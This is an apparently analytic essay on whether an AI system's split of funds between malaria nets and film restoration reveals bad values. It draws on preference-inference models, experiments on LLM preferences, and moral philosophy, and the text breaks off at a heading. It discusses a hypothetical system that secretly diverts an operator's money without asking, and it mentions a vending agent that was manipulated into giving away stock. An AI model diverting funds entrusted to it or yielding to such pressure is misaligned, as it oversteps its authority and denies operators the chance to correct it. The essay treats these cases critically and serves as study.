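P(a) = e^(β·r(a)) / Σ e^(β·r(b)), summed over every available option b

Here β measures rationality. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always takes the best option.

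Suppose the system decides separately where each unit of money goes, and 70 units out of 100 go to nets. The odds of nets against films are then 7 to 3. According to the formula, these odds equal e raised to β times the difference in reward, so

β × (r(nets) − r(films)) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

If β is 1, the difference in reward is 0.85. If β is 0.1, the difference is 8.5, and the system strongly prefers nets but is so erratic that 30 units still go to the film laboratory. If β is 10, the difference is 0.085, and the system is careful but barely prefers nets. Caring so little about preventing malaria might be a moral fault, while being erratic is a fault of ability. But both systems would be expected to spend 70 units on nets every month, so observing more months would give a more precise estimate of β times the difference in reward without separating the two.

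The same ambiguity affects comparisons between systems. If a second system splits its money 90/10, its product is ln(9), or about 2.2. It may prefer nets 2.6 times as strongly as the first system, or prefer them equally and act on that preference 2.6 times as consistently.

Ratios within a single system are easier to recover. Suppose the first system also chooses nets over vaccines at odds of 3 to 2, which gives a product of about 0.41. If β is the same for both choices, the gap between nets and films is about twice the gap between nets and vaccines, whatever the value of β. Yamin and colleagues reported only ratios when they estimated the costs behind models' medical decisions, because multiplying every cost and the amount of noise by the same number would have left the predicted choices unchanged.

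Even these ratios depend on how the model represents mistakes. If the payment software shows the system twice the true price of nets every month, someone who fitted the noisy-choice model without knowing about this systematic error would conclude that the system likes nets less than it does. The model also rules out the anti-greedy explanation only because researchers do not allow β to be negative.

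### Assumptions that people share

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. If a man pats his pockets outside a locked door and swears, hardly anyone thinks he wanted to be locked out. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that their theorem applies to human observers too. They concluded that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They called these "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They hoped that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would suffice to infer the rest.

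Two assumptions would remove much of the ambiguity in our example. The first, that agents usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, rules out the anti-greedy explanation. The second, that agents care about outcomes and not about performing the exact actions they happen to perform, rules out the greedy explanation. The indifferent explanation is harder to dismiss for an AI system than for a person, because a system following a standing instruction to spend 30 per cent on culture might have no preference about films.

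People also agree less than the example of the man outside the door suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cited a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments that Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published in 1974, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

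Assumptions that work for people may also mislead us about machines. If a person could explain in detail how nets prevent malaria and then spent the money on films, we would probably infer that they didn't care enough. But a language model might explain something in one task and fail to use it in another. An observer who assumed the same of the model would then mistake a failure of planning for a lack of concern.

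### Observing varied situations

Watching the system in new situations helps to separate explanations that predict different behaviour. Hume's test of correcting an agent's beliefs would distinguish the poor estimator from the film lover. After learning that films save no lives, only the poor estimator would move its last 30 units to nets.

If an agent is known to be perfectly rational, this method can reveal much about its reward function. A single choice may fit many reward functions, but the agent's choices in each new environment rule out some of them. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, wouldn't change the agent's choices, so the method can't detect these differences. This ambiguity is harmless because the agent's ranking of outcomes stays the same.

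However, the observer may not know how rational the agent is, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes an observer who knows the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. If the system moves its money to nets after hearing the facts, an indifferent planner that spends 70/30 before the correction and 100/0 after it would behave the same way. An explanation and its exact opposite also predict the same behaviour everywhere, so no experiment on behaviour can separate them. Observing the system in varied situations helps only once shared assumptions have narrowed the explanations to ones that make different predictions.

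This problem arises in practice when people manipulate an AI system. When journalists talked Anthropic's vending agent into giving its stock away, one possible explanation was that it wanted to make money but had lost control of its choices. Another was that it wanted to make money in ordinary conversations and to be generous in conversations like that one. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss both kinds of explanation and show that both can fit everything an agent does. Most people would choose the first, because they assume that someone's values do not normally reverse the moment another person pressures them. Experiments designed to separate inability from unwillingness also need such assumptions, though often weaker ones.

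### Evidence from inside the system and from its training

An observer can also look at how the system reaches its decisions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob is unlikely to have the four tens he would need to beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she chooses to call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands.

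Alice may call because she wants to win money and thinks she has the better hand. Or she may call because she is attracted to Bob, thinks he has the better hand, and wants to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. We could tell which one she has if we could read the procedure she follows. If she wanted to win, she would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. If she wanted Bob to win, she would estimate her chance from his behaviour and call if it was below one half.

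This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure represent. Labels such as "chance of winning" make Alice's procedure easy to read, but brains and the numbers inside a language model have no such labels. Researchers would first have to show that some internal quantity represents lives saved, and then that the system is trying to increase it. The choice probabilities that Buchanan and Foster read directly from models do not establish either point, because the probability of choosing "A" does not show why the model favours it.

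A system's training history can supply a missing reward function. Some game-playing systems go round in circles to collect points. An observer might think such a system was trying to finish the course and failing, but learning that its developers had rewarded points would correct this mistake.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) describes one reading on which an AI system's "preferences" are simply whatever training reinforced. If developers rewarded the film-buying system for funding films, it would prefer films by definition. This settles the question too quickly, because a training record shows what developers rewarded, not what the system learned. On a second, metaphorical reading, preferences are only a convenient way to summarise behaviour and need not describe any internal state. An observer who accepts this can stop looking for the true explanation, but has little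 reason to condemn the system for its values.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

Another approach is to model mistakes and estimate them at the same time as preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for the language models Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

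Each model played three games with a scripted partner whose rule it was given. In the first, players could contribute to a public good. In the second, they had to contribute enough to avoid the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they drew on a common resource that could run out. A game lasted one to five rounds, and in each round the model received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure how much a model's choices varied within the same scenario.

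They represented the model's preferences with the utility function

U = {w₁[(1 − a)X + aY] − w₂|X − Y| + w₃E} / 10

X is the model's own money, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The altruism parameter a runs from 0, for a model that cares only about its own money, to 1, for one that cares only about its partner's. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ apply to money, inequality and the environment, respectively, and their absolute values must add up to 1. Without this rule, it would again be impossible to separate the scale of the preferences from the consistency of the choices.

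Five other parameters describe how the model turns these preferences into actions: the precision of its choices (the β of the noisy-choice model), how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how inclined it is to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random.

A simple case shows why the planning parameters matter. Suppose that each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.6 to the partner, and that inequality and the environment don't matter. In a single round, a model that contributes a token loses 0.4 and its partner gains 0.6, so contributing is worthwhile only if a is above 0.4. But if the partner copies the model's last move, contributing a token also earns the model 0.6 in the next round, for a net gain of 0.2. A completely selfish model that looks ahead would contribute, while a fairly altruistic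 one that doesn't look ahead would keep its tokens. Someone who ignored planning would conclude that the selfish model was the more altruistic of the two.

Abels and colleagues tested their method by instructing the models what to value. They wrote 24 profiles, 23 of which had numerical targets, and compared those targets with the method's estimates. The correlations were 0.89 for the public good, 0.92 for the shared loss and 0.87 for the common resource. The average estimate was 0.05 for instructions to show no altruism and 0.93 for instructions to show complete altruism.

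Finer differences were harder to recover. Target weights of one third and one half on money produced average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. When models were instructed to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the shared-loss game and 0.88 in the public-good game, but only 0.42 in the common-resource game. The models may not have fully adopted the priority in the last game, or the method may have estimated their priorities wrongly. The instructions are not enough to determine which explanation is right, because they specify only what the models were supposed to value.

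The joint estimates predicted choices in new scenarios better than a version that fixed the preferences at their instructed values and estimated only the errors. They also generally did better than a version that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning. Differences in both preferences and decision-making therefore seem useful for describing these models.

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 separate preference tests made up of one-off choices. Without instructions about what to value, all three models appeared in these tests to care roughly equally about their own money and their partner's, but their estimated altruism in the games was close to zero. Difficulty with planning ahead cannot fully explain this difference, because the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

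Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. They had to make assumptions before they saw any choices, including that precision cannot be negative and is probably high. These assumptions gave only about a 0.3% probability to values of 1/β above 0.15. If an observer applied them to the film-buying system's 7-to-3 split, with rewards on the same scale, the difference in reward would almost certainly come out below about 0.13. The observer would conclude that the system had a weak preference and pursued it well, mainly because the assumptions had almost ruled out a strong preference pursued badly. Hundreds of varied scenarios can correct some assumptions of this kind, but not where two explanations predict the same choices.

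### Separating the system's preferences from the operator's

A system that spends money for someone else may be following that person's preferences, its own or a mixture of the two. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks when an observer could tell. The model gives each option x a positive weight u(x) for the human and v(x) for the AI system, and assumes that each would choose an option with a probability proportional to its weight. The system follows the human with probability α and otherwise follows its own preferences:

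P(x) = α · u(x)/Σu + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv

Suleymanov calls α "compliance" and the similarity between u and v "alignment". A perfectly compliant system and a perfectly aligned one make the same choices as the human, so observers cannot tell them apart. But if the compliant system's own preferences differ greatly from the human's, even a small drop in compliance could cause a lot of harm.

Suleymanov proves that if an observer can see both the human's choices and the system's, and the two differ, the data determine α exactly and both sets of weights up to their scale. The proof uses changes in the menu: an agent with only one set of weights keeps the same odds between two options when a third is removed, but a system that mixes two different sets usually does not.

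One of Suleymanov's numerical examples fits our case. Suppose the operator's weights for nets, vaccines and films are 3, 2 and 1, the system's own weights are 1, 2 and 3, and α is one half. Offered all three, the system chooses each a third of the time and looks impartial. If films are unavailable, it chooses nets with probability 7/15 and vaccines with probability 8/15, so the odds have changed. To recover α, we first measure this change by multiplying across the two menus:

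(1/3 × 8/15) − (1/3 × 7/15) = 1/45

The operator chooses nets and vaccines with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3 from the full menu, and 3/5 and 2/5 when films are unavailable. A similar calculation that combines the operator's choices with the system's gives

(1/3 × 2/5) + (1/2 × 8/15) − (1/3 × 3/5) − (1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45

Dividing the first result by the second gives α = 1/2. We can then subtract the operator's share from the system's choices to find that the system on its own would choose nets, vaccines and films with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

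The calculation assumes that only a mixture of preferences changes the odds. Buchanan and Foster's language models changed their odds when offered a worse third portfolio, probably because they handle lists unreliably. An observer who trusted Suleymanov's model too readily might mistake this for a hidden set of preferences. A partial safeguard is to compare the values of α from different pairs of menus. Every pair that shows a change in the odds should give the same value, so the model is wrong if the values differ by more than sampling error.

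The weights also combine values with ability. In the noisy-choice model, an option's weight is e^(β·r), where r is the option's reward and β measures how consistently the system chooses options with higher rewards. If a system gives films three times the weight of nets, β times the difference in reward is ln(3), or about 1.1. Suleymanov's method can show that the system's own choices would favour films, but not whether it strongly prefers them or consistently follows a slight preference.

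Suleymanov shows that when an observer sees only the system's choices, and there are at least four options, the choices almost always determine the two sets of weights but not which set belongs to the human. A system that follows its operator's preference for nets 70% of the time and its own preference for films the other 30% would behave exactly like one that follows its operator's preference for films 30% of the time and its own preference for nets the other 70%. To tell them apart, the observer would have to know the operator's preferences or assume that the system obeys more than half the time.

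## Whether spending on non-urgent goods shows an agent to be bad

Suppose the operator has ruled out the innocent explanations and found that the system values restored films for their own sake, knows what nets do, and could have bought more nets. The observer who called the system bad now has the right facts, but still needs a moral argument and a definition of "bad".

### Three senses of "good"

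People call an agent good for producing good results, for aiming at what is good, or for deserving praise. An agent can meet some of these standards and not others. A company that buys bed nets only to improve its reputation protects people from malaria without aiming at anything good. A careful donor whose nets turn out to be defective protects nobody, but meant well and may deserve praise.

The spending bears most directly on results. Anyone who knows what nets and restorations achieve, and what else the 100 units could have bought, can estimate how much good the spending did and how much more it could have done. The spending is weaker evidence about aims, because inferring values from purchases requires assumptions about what the system believed and how well it planned. It is weaker still as grounds for praise or blame, because the observer must also show that the system is the kind of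 thing that can be responsible for its actions.

Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could be a moral agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that a system with a complex enough organisation could in principle have the rationality and judgment that moral agency requires. The other holds that current systems fall short because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

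Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that only an agent that makes commitments and regards its actions as its own can be morally responsible. On his account, a language model has learned from data to map inputs to probable outputs, and those outputs are not commitments. Models usually pick each word partly at random, but he denies that this randomness amounts to choice. One could object that a complete description of a person's brain might also be a mapping from inputs to outputs, and few people would conclude that the person never chose anything. Keshet considers several objections, including compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do, and concludes that none establishes genuine agency in language models.

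*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that if moral competence requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it.

If the sceptics are right, any blame for the films belongs to the people who built or instructed the system, not to the system itself. The system could still produce bad results, and it could still have the wrong aims. An operator deciding whether to trust it with more money mainly needs to know whether it does either. The claim that the system is bad is therefore easiest to defend as a claim about its aims.

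### The drowning child

The best-known argument for condemning the films comes from the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), which discusses nine million refugees from East Bengal. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million.

He asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. They ought to wade in, although it will muddy their clothes, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a child's death. He stated the underlying principle in two strengths:

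- The strong principle: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
- The weak principle: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

Neither principle makes an exception for distance or for the number of other people who could help. A refugee ten thousand miles away matters as much as a neighbour's child, and relief organisations can help the refugee almost as effectively as the child. Singer pointed out that people can't justify giving only £5 by saying that £5 from everyone in their position would be enough for the refugees, because not everyone gives £5.

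Singer's argument implies that buying new clothes to look well dressed is wrong when the money could save someone from starving. He thought giving to famine relief was a duty, whereas people usually think of it as charity, which is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. The strong principle, which he preferred, seems to require people to give until giving more would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it relieved. Even the weak principle would require them to give up so many trivial purchases that consumer society would slow down and might disappear.

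Films are a harder case than clothes, because restoring a film can benefit many people for a long time. Under the weak principle, an agent that sincerely considers old films morally significant can keep funding their restoration. In a later postscript, Singer conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that people could consider even fashionable clothes morally significant without being obviously irrational. He concluded that the weak principle makes the duty too easy to avoid. Under the strong principle, the agent can fund the restorations only if they are comparable in importance to the illness and death that 30 more units of nets would prevent. Singer evidently doubted that culture could meet this standard, since he complained that Australia's aid to Bengal was less than a twelfth of the cost of Sydney's new opera house.

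His argument is about which actions are wrong, and an agent can act wrongly without being bad. He expected very few people to do everything they ought to do. He also remarked that his society would consider a wealthy man very generous for giving 5 per cent of his income to famine relief. The film-buying system gives 70 per cent of its budget to nets. If the other 30 per cent shows that it is bad, almost everyone with money to spare is worse, probably including the observer. This comparison is slightly unfair to people, because the system doesn't have to pay rent or feed children.

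### Strong desires and urgent claims

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argued that the strength of a desire does not determine how urgent a claim is. He thought that subjective standards, which compare what happens to different people solely by their own preferences, lead to judgments that strongly conflict with our intuitions about whose claims are most urgent. His argument could answer someone who defends the films by saying that some people want them very badly.

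His famous example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Although the man wants the monument more, he has a weaker claim to other people's help with it than to their help in getting enough to eat. The philosopher Thomas Nagel later argued similarly that anyone has a reason to want another person's bad headache to stop, but other people have little reason to care whether that person climbs Kilimanjaro, however much the climb matters to the climber.

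Suppose a film lover would skip meals for a month to see a lost comedy restored, while a parent in a malarial region would skip meals for only a week to get a mosquito net. A subjective standard, which measures desire by what people would sacrifice, ranks the comedy first, while an objective standard ranks the net first because it protects a child from malaria. A system that ranked causes by how strongly people wanted them could therefore neglect urgent needs while sincerely trying to give people what they want. Its priorities would reflect a questionable moral theory rather than a lack of concern for people.

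Defenders of subjective standards can call the objective one paternalistic, since it overrides what people think is important. Scanlon himself found the reasons for using an objective standard inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, it would be circular to say that food is urgent because people are entitled to help getting it, and that they are entitled to help because food is urgent.

Scanlon returned to the subject two decades later in a lecture, *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), arguing that the measures of well-being we use in moral argument depend on what we think people owe one another. John Rawls's list of primary social goods, such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, leaves out much of what makes a life happy or successful because it is meant to cover only what social institutions should provide. On this approach, calling nets urgent is partly a judgment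 about what people can claim from others, and does not imply that only urgent things are worth doing.

The lecture also describes someone who works to save Venice from collapse for reasons unrelated to their own benefit. A rich friend who saved Venice for that person's sake would be acting for an odd reason, because Venice is worth saving for what it is. Similarly, a system that funds film restoration may be responding to the value of the films rather than indulging itself or anyone else. This is a defence against the charge of selfishness, though people who need nets still have the more urgent claim.

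### Moral saints

Singer's strong principle would leave little room in anyone's life for films. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) asked what a person who was as morally good as possible would be like, and said she was glad not to be one. Her Loving Saint finds happiness in making other people happy, while her Rational Saint wants what most people want but gives it up out of duty. Either one would spend all their time on things like feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam, and would have none left for reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving their backhand.

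Wolf thought that the Loving Saint and the Rational Saint both lack, or deny, "an identifiable, personal self". The Loving Saint gives up his fishing trip so easily that he seems never to have loved fishing, and the Rational Saint seems to have something wrong with him that stops him enjoying life. Wolf was objecting to more than the saints' narrow interests. An Olympic swimmer may have narrow interests too, but she gives up other things for something she loves more.

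Her remarks on cooking apply almost directly to the films. She could think of no plausible argument that making a duck pâté in pastry is the best use of the resources. She wrote that if fine cooking is justified, it is because people have decided not to justify every activity against morally better alternatives. She thought a moral saint would probably have to give up cultivating the finer arts for the same reason.

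In *Saints*, the philosopher Robert Adams (1984) objected to her portrait, replying that real saints are neither bland nor lacking in individuality. St Francis was eccentric, and Gandhi offended people by being very truthful rather than very nice. This is a good answer to the claim that saints are dull, but saints still have limited time and money, and they cannot spend the same hours or money on both the poor and the oboe.

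Wolf thought it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa was a morally better person than Katharine Hepburn, but she rejected the assumption that it is always better to be morally better. She thought a person could have good reasons, not just excuses, for developing a talent instead of becoming morally better. If she is right, a system that funds films may fall short of moral perfection without being bad.

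Her argument is less useful against someone who thinks the films violate a duty. She was asking what kinds of people it is good to be, and she said that her claims mainly questioned how much of life morality should govern, rather than conflicting with any particular moral theory. She also admitted that the happiness people gain from a more rounded life is tiny compared with the good they could do by caring for the sick and starving.

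### Permission to pursue one's own projects

Other philosophers argue that morality permits us to pursue our own projects. Arthur held that we may give greater weight to our own interests and purposes because they are ours. *The Strength and Scope of Duty* (Davis 2024) describes a moderate view, popular among philosophers, that we must give some aid but not so much that we can no longer live by our own values. On this view, a person who gave generously to malaria charities could spend the rest of their money on old films without doing wrong.

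Singer replied that favouring our own purposes because they are ours conflicts with the impartiality that moral judgment involves. He allowed that, because human altruism is limited, things may normally go better if each person takes primary responsibility for their own life. But he thought this rule of thumb should be set aside when people are starving. The disagreement is over whether a person's projects have special moral weight for that person, or matter only as much as they would to an impartial stranger.

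The permission is hard to extend to an AI system because the reasons for it concern human lives. A person who gave up every project for the sake of others would lose much of what makes life worth living. People also tire, and Singer accepted that exhausted people are less effective at helping. As far as anyone knows, the film-buying system does not need films to recover from buying nets. The limits of human altruism may not apply to it either, since developers could train a system to care about strangers as much as about anything else.

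For the same reason, Wolf's complaint about the missing self may not apply to an AI system. It is sad for a person to have no interests beyond duty, but a system that never had a personal self would lose nothing by spending everything on malaria nets. Wolf also thought we could judge which interests it would be good for someone to have. People might find a system that appreciates films better company than one that talks only about malaria. That would give developers a reason to create such a system, but not give the system a right to spend money on its tastes.

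A future system might have a better claim to pursue its own projects. If it worked on a project for years, organised its other activities around it, and suffered if someone made it stop, the reasons for letting people pursue their own projects would begin to apply. Whether it could suffer is a question about moral status, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* distinguishes from the ability to act for moral reasons. A system could have either without the other, just as a baby can suffer but can't be blamed. We would therefore need separate evidence to decide whether the system may have its own projects and whether it deserves blame for choosing bad ones.

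Davis sketches a third position, on which people have no obligation to contribute to aid unless they have voluntarily taken one on. On this view, an AI system would have no general duty to contribute, even if it had no life of its own. But few people who condemn the films will accept that premise. If the moderate view is right instead, and the system has no life of its own, anyone defending its spending has to show that the films were worth the money from an impartial point of view.

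### An impartial agent may still fund films

Suppose that an agent cares only about doing the most good. It spends n units of money on nets and f on films, with n + f = 100. Nets do 10√n units of good and films do 5√f, so a given sum does twice as much good if it all goes to nets as it does if it all goes to films. An observer might expect the agent to buy only nets, which would do 10√100 = 100 units of good.

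But each further unit of nets does less good than the one before. The next unit does about 5/√n if it goes to nets and 2.5/√f if it goes to films. The agent should move money towards whichever figure is higher until they are equal:

5/√n = 2.5/√f, so √n = 2√f, and n = 4f

Since the two amounts add up to 100, the best split is 80 units for nets and 20 for films. This produces 89.4 + 22.4 = 111.8 units of good, almost 12% more than buying only nets. The system's 70/30 split produces about 111.1, less than 1% below the best split. An observer who accepted these figures would have very little reason to criticize the system's choice.

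The agent spends four times as much on nets, although an equal amount of money does only twice as much good there. The ratio between two budgets is therefore a poor measure of how much more the spender values one cause than the other. Singer overlooked this when he compared Britain's £14.75 million in aid to Bengal with the £440 million it expected to spend developing the Concorde airliner. He inferred that the government valued the aircraft more than thirty times as highly as the refugees' lives. But if returns followed the square-root pattern, a government that valued an equal amount of spending on Concorde about 5.5 times as highly would also spend about 30 times as much on it.

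The result depends heavily on how quickly the marginal benefit of nets declines. Suppose instead that every unit of nets does the same amount of good, c, while spending f on films still does 5√f. The agent should fund films until their marginal benefit, 2.5/√f, falls to c. This means spending f = 6.25/c² on films, or the whole budget if that is less.

| Good done by each unit of nets (c) | Best spending on nets | Best spending on films |
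|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 93.75 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 99.75 | 0.25 |

When c is 1, spending all 100 units on nets does 100 units of good, as before. But the best amount to spend on films falls from 20 units to 6.25, because the hundredth unit of nets now does as much good as the first. Spending 30 units on films would be best only if c were about 0.46. The best amount for films never reaches zero in this example, but only because the square-root formula makes the first small amount spent on them extremely valuable.

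A constant return is more realistic for a small donor. Adding 100 units to a fund that protects millions of people barely changes its size, so the last unit buys about as much protection as the first. If the return on films were also constant, the agent should put everything into whichever cause did more good per unit. A small donor who splits money between two huge causes therefore needs a reason other than diminishing returns.

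Using the numbers 10 and 5 also involves a moral judgment, because it puts the enjoyment of films and the prevention of malaria on one scale, where enough enjoyment can outweigh an illness. Someone who accepts Scanlon's distinction might give urgent benefits more weight. Doubling the weight of nets in the square-root example cuts the best spending on films from 20 units to about 6, and giving urgent needs absolute priority cuts it to zero. By contrast, an agent permitted to count its own projects 1.3 times as heavily would choose almost exactly a 70/30 split, so a modest moral disagreement would be enough to explain the system's spending.

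### Later benefits, other funders and doubt

Spending on something non-urgent now can meet more urgent needs later. If restoring a popular film costs 30 units and brings in 45 from ticket sales, the system could then buy 50 per cent more nets than it could have bought with the original 30. Singer allowed for this kind of reasoning when he warned that a country giving away 40 per cent of its national income might slow its economy so much that it gave less in the end than if it had given 25 per cent. For the smaller share to produce more aid, the economy would have to be more than 60 per cent larger than it would be under the larger share.

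Nets bought next year will not help people who die of malaria this year. When the money arrives, the agent also has to spend it on urgent needs. If the 45 units go into another film, and that film's proceeds go into a third, promising future nets is no longer a good defence.

Other donors can change the best split even more. Suppose they have already spent 300 units on nets and the square-root formulas apply to the total. The best total for nets is still four times the total for films, so the system should spend 20 units on nets and 80 on films, which brings the totals to 320 and 80. If others had instead spent 25 units on films and nothing on nets, the system should spend all 100 on nets. An observer who saw only these two months might think the system had come to care strongly about films and then stopped.

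Donors who act at the same time can each make a good decision and still get a poor result together. Suppose that five copies of the system each see 300 units spent on nets and none on films, and do not know about one another. Each spends 80 units on films and 20 on nets, so nets and films end up with 400 units each. The best split of those 800 units would have been 640 for nets and 160 for films. Singer discussed a similar problem with famine relief, where some of the sacrifice will be unnecessary if everyone gives as much as possible without knowing that others are doing the same. He answered that people should take account of what others have given or will probably give. The five copies had good aims but were mistaken about what others were doing.

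An agent may also be unsure which moral view is correct. Suppose it thinks films are equally likely to have the value in the square-root example or to count for nothing while people lack nets. If it maximises expected good, it will halve the weight of films and spend about 6 units on them. This calculation assumes that good can be measured on the same scale under both views, which is hard to justify. The agent could instead divide the budget between the views in proportion to their probabilities. If it thought there was a 30 per cent chance that culture should come first, it would split the budget 70/30.

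An uncertain agent still has good reason to favour urgent needs, though not always to spend everything on them. Singer started from the claim that it is bad when people suffer or die because they have no food, shelter or medical care, and he expected most readers to agree for one reason or another. People disagree much more about how valuable an old film is.

### Money that belongs to someone else

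The arguments so far treat the 100 units as the agent's own, but an AI system usually spends somebody else's money. Suppose the operator runs a film foundation and has told the system to spend 30 units a month on restoration. If the system secretly sends those units to the malaria fund, its aim may be admirable and the results may be better, but it has betrayed the operator's trust. Spending the units on films as instructed shows that the system is reliable, but is little evidence of what it would do with its own money.

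Singer's strong principle does not require us to prevent something bad if doing so means "doing something that is wrong in itself", and misusing money held in trust may be an example. But he also thought that preventing mass starvation was at least as pressing as upholding property norms, and he quoted Thomas Aquinas's view that whatever a person has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor. A reader could therefore use Singer to argue for or against the secret donation.

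The pond example shows that faithfulness to an employer has limits. If an employee in a borrowed uniform sees the child drowning, she should wade in, even though it will ruin the uniform. She has no time to ask, the damage is small, and any decent employer would agree. The system has time to ask about its monthly budget. It can tell the operator what 30 more units of nets would do and suggest a change. If it diverts the money without asking, the operator loses the chance to correct it when it is wrong about the nets.

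In the original case, the operator told the system to spend the money as it saw fit, so the system cannot defend buying the films by saying it was ordered to. Such an instruction also rarely means that any purchase is acceptable, and a sensible agent would consider what the operator probably had in mind. It would do the same before giving things away. Anthropic's vending agent gave away stock that it was supposed to sell for the shop, so even a kind motive would not have made this plainly good conduct.

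### Choices that would count as evidence of bad values

Buying films is weak evidence of bad values when the alternative was expensive, uncertain or someone else's decision, and stronger evidence when fewer of these excuses apply. Cullity, in *Beneficence, Rights and Citizenship*, observes that refusing to help a stranger in urgent need is wrong if we could do it easily, and that few people feel the needs of distant strangers with the same force. Someone who walks past a child drowning in a pond gives us more reason to think them callous than someone who doesn't donate to a malaria charity, because the person at the pond can see the child and has almost nothing to lose by helping.

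An operator could look for choices like the one at the pond. Suppose another donor offers to add 100 units to the net fund for every unit the system moves there from films. Keeping 30 units for films might be reasonable without the offer, but it is very hard to justify with it. In the example with constant returns, 30 units was the best amount to spend on films when c was 0.46. The offer would raise c to about 46, and the best amount would fall to almost nothing. If the system understood the offer, believed it and was free to accept, but still kept all 30 units for films, it would be giving hardly any weight to the people who need nets.

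Suppose the system notices a wrong digit in the account number for the operator's own donation to the net supplier. It can point this out in one sentence, without giving up any films. A single failure to do so could be an oversight, which is easy to mistake for callousness. It would be harder to excuse the system if, across many cases, it always reported wrong account numbers for the film laboratory but never for suppliers of nets, vaccines or clean water. That pattern would show that it could spot and report such errors. Unless someone had told it to report only the laboratory's, the most likely explanation would be that it did not care whether the people who needed those supplies got them.

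A system that paid to stop the nets from arriving, even though this did nothing for films, would be worse still. Indifference would not explain that, because an indifferent agent has no reason to spend money on making people worse off.

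## Whether the choices of AI systems express stable values

Suppose the system always corrects account numbers for the film laboratory and never for the net supplier. If the pattern disappeared when the operator reworded the monthly instruction, it would be better evidence about the effect of the wording than about the system's values. If the system praised films whenever anyone asked but did no more for them than for nets, the praise would also be weak evidence that it values films. To infer values from priorities, an observer therefore needs evidence that the choices hold across wordings and settings (stability) and that the preferences affect what the system goes on to do (carry-over).

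### Even splits and how wording moves them

Economists have tested stability with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. A purely selfish player keeps it all. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that anyone can download, from developers including Mistral, Microsoft and Google, though they used the two largest in only some exercises. Most models offered close to half.

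They described these choices with a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the player's own money and y is the other player's. The parameter α measures how much the player dislikes having less than the other, and β how much it dislikes having more. Suppose a player with 100 units to divide is keeping more than half. Giving away one more unit costs it 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so giving is worthwhile if β is greater than 0.5. A player with β = 0.54 will split the money equally, while one with β = 0.46 will keep everything. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) put β at about 0.542 for Google's Gemma, just above the 0.5 threshold where the predicted choice changes.

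People usually mind having less than others more than they mind having more. Gemma showed the reverse, and accepted almost any positive offer when another player divided the money. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar behaviour in other models. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game. GPT also accepted offers as low as $1 in all 100 simulated games where it could reject an unfair offer and leave both players with nothing. These choices could reflect a strong concern for others, or they could result from developers training the models to be agreeable. Cook and colleagues discuss the second possibility at length.

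They also found that the models' generosity was easily changed. When they presented the same division as a currency exchange, the models moved towards keeping the money. Switching from the first person to the third also changed the results, as did control vectors, which alter a model's internal numbers in a direction associated with a concept. Asking a model to play a person with a particular background had less effect. In a longer game, where a job seeker accepts or rejects a series of wage offers, the models' choices were less consistent and harder to steer.

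The effect of the currency exchange has more than one explanation. A model that cares about fairness might not realise that an exchange affects another person, in which case its beliefs changed but not its values. Or it may have read about the dictator game and learned that half is the usual answer. Cook and colleagues saw signs in the models' written reasoning that the models recognised standard economics experiments, and did not try to separate this knowledge from preference. Disguising the game would remove both the cue to give the usual answer and the cue to be fair.

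### Letting models abstain

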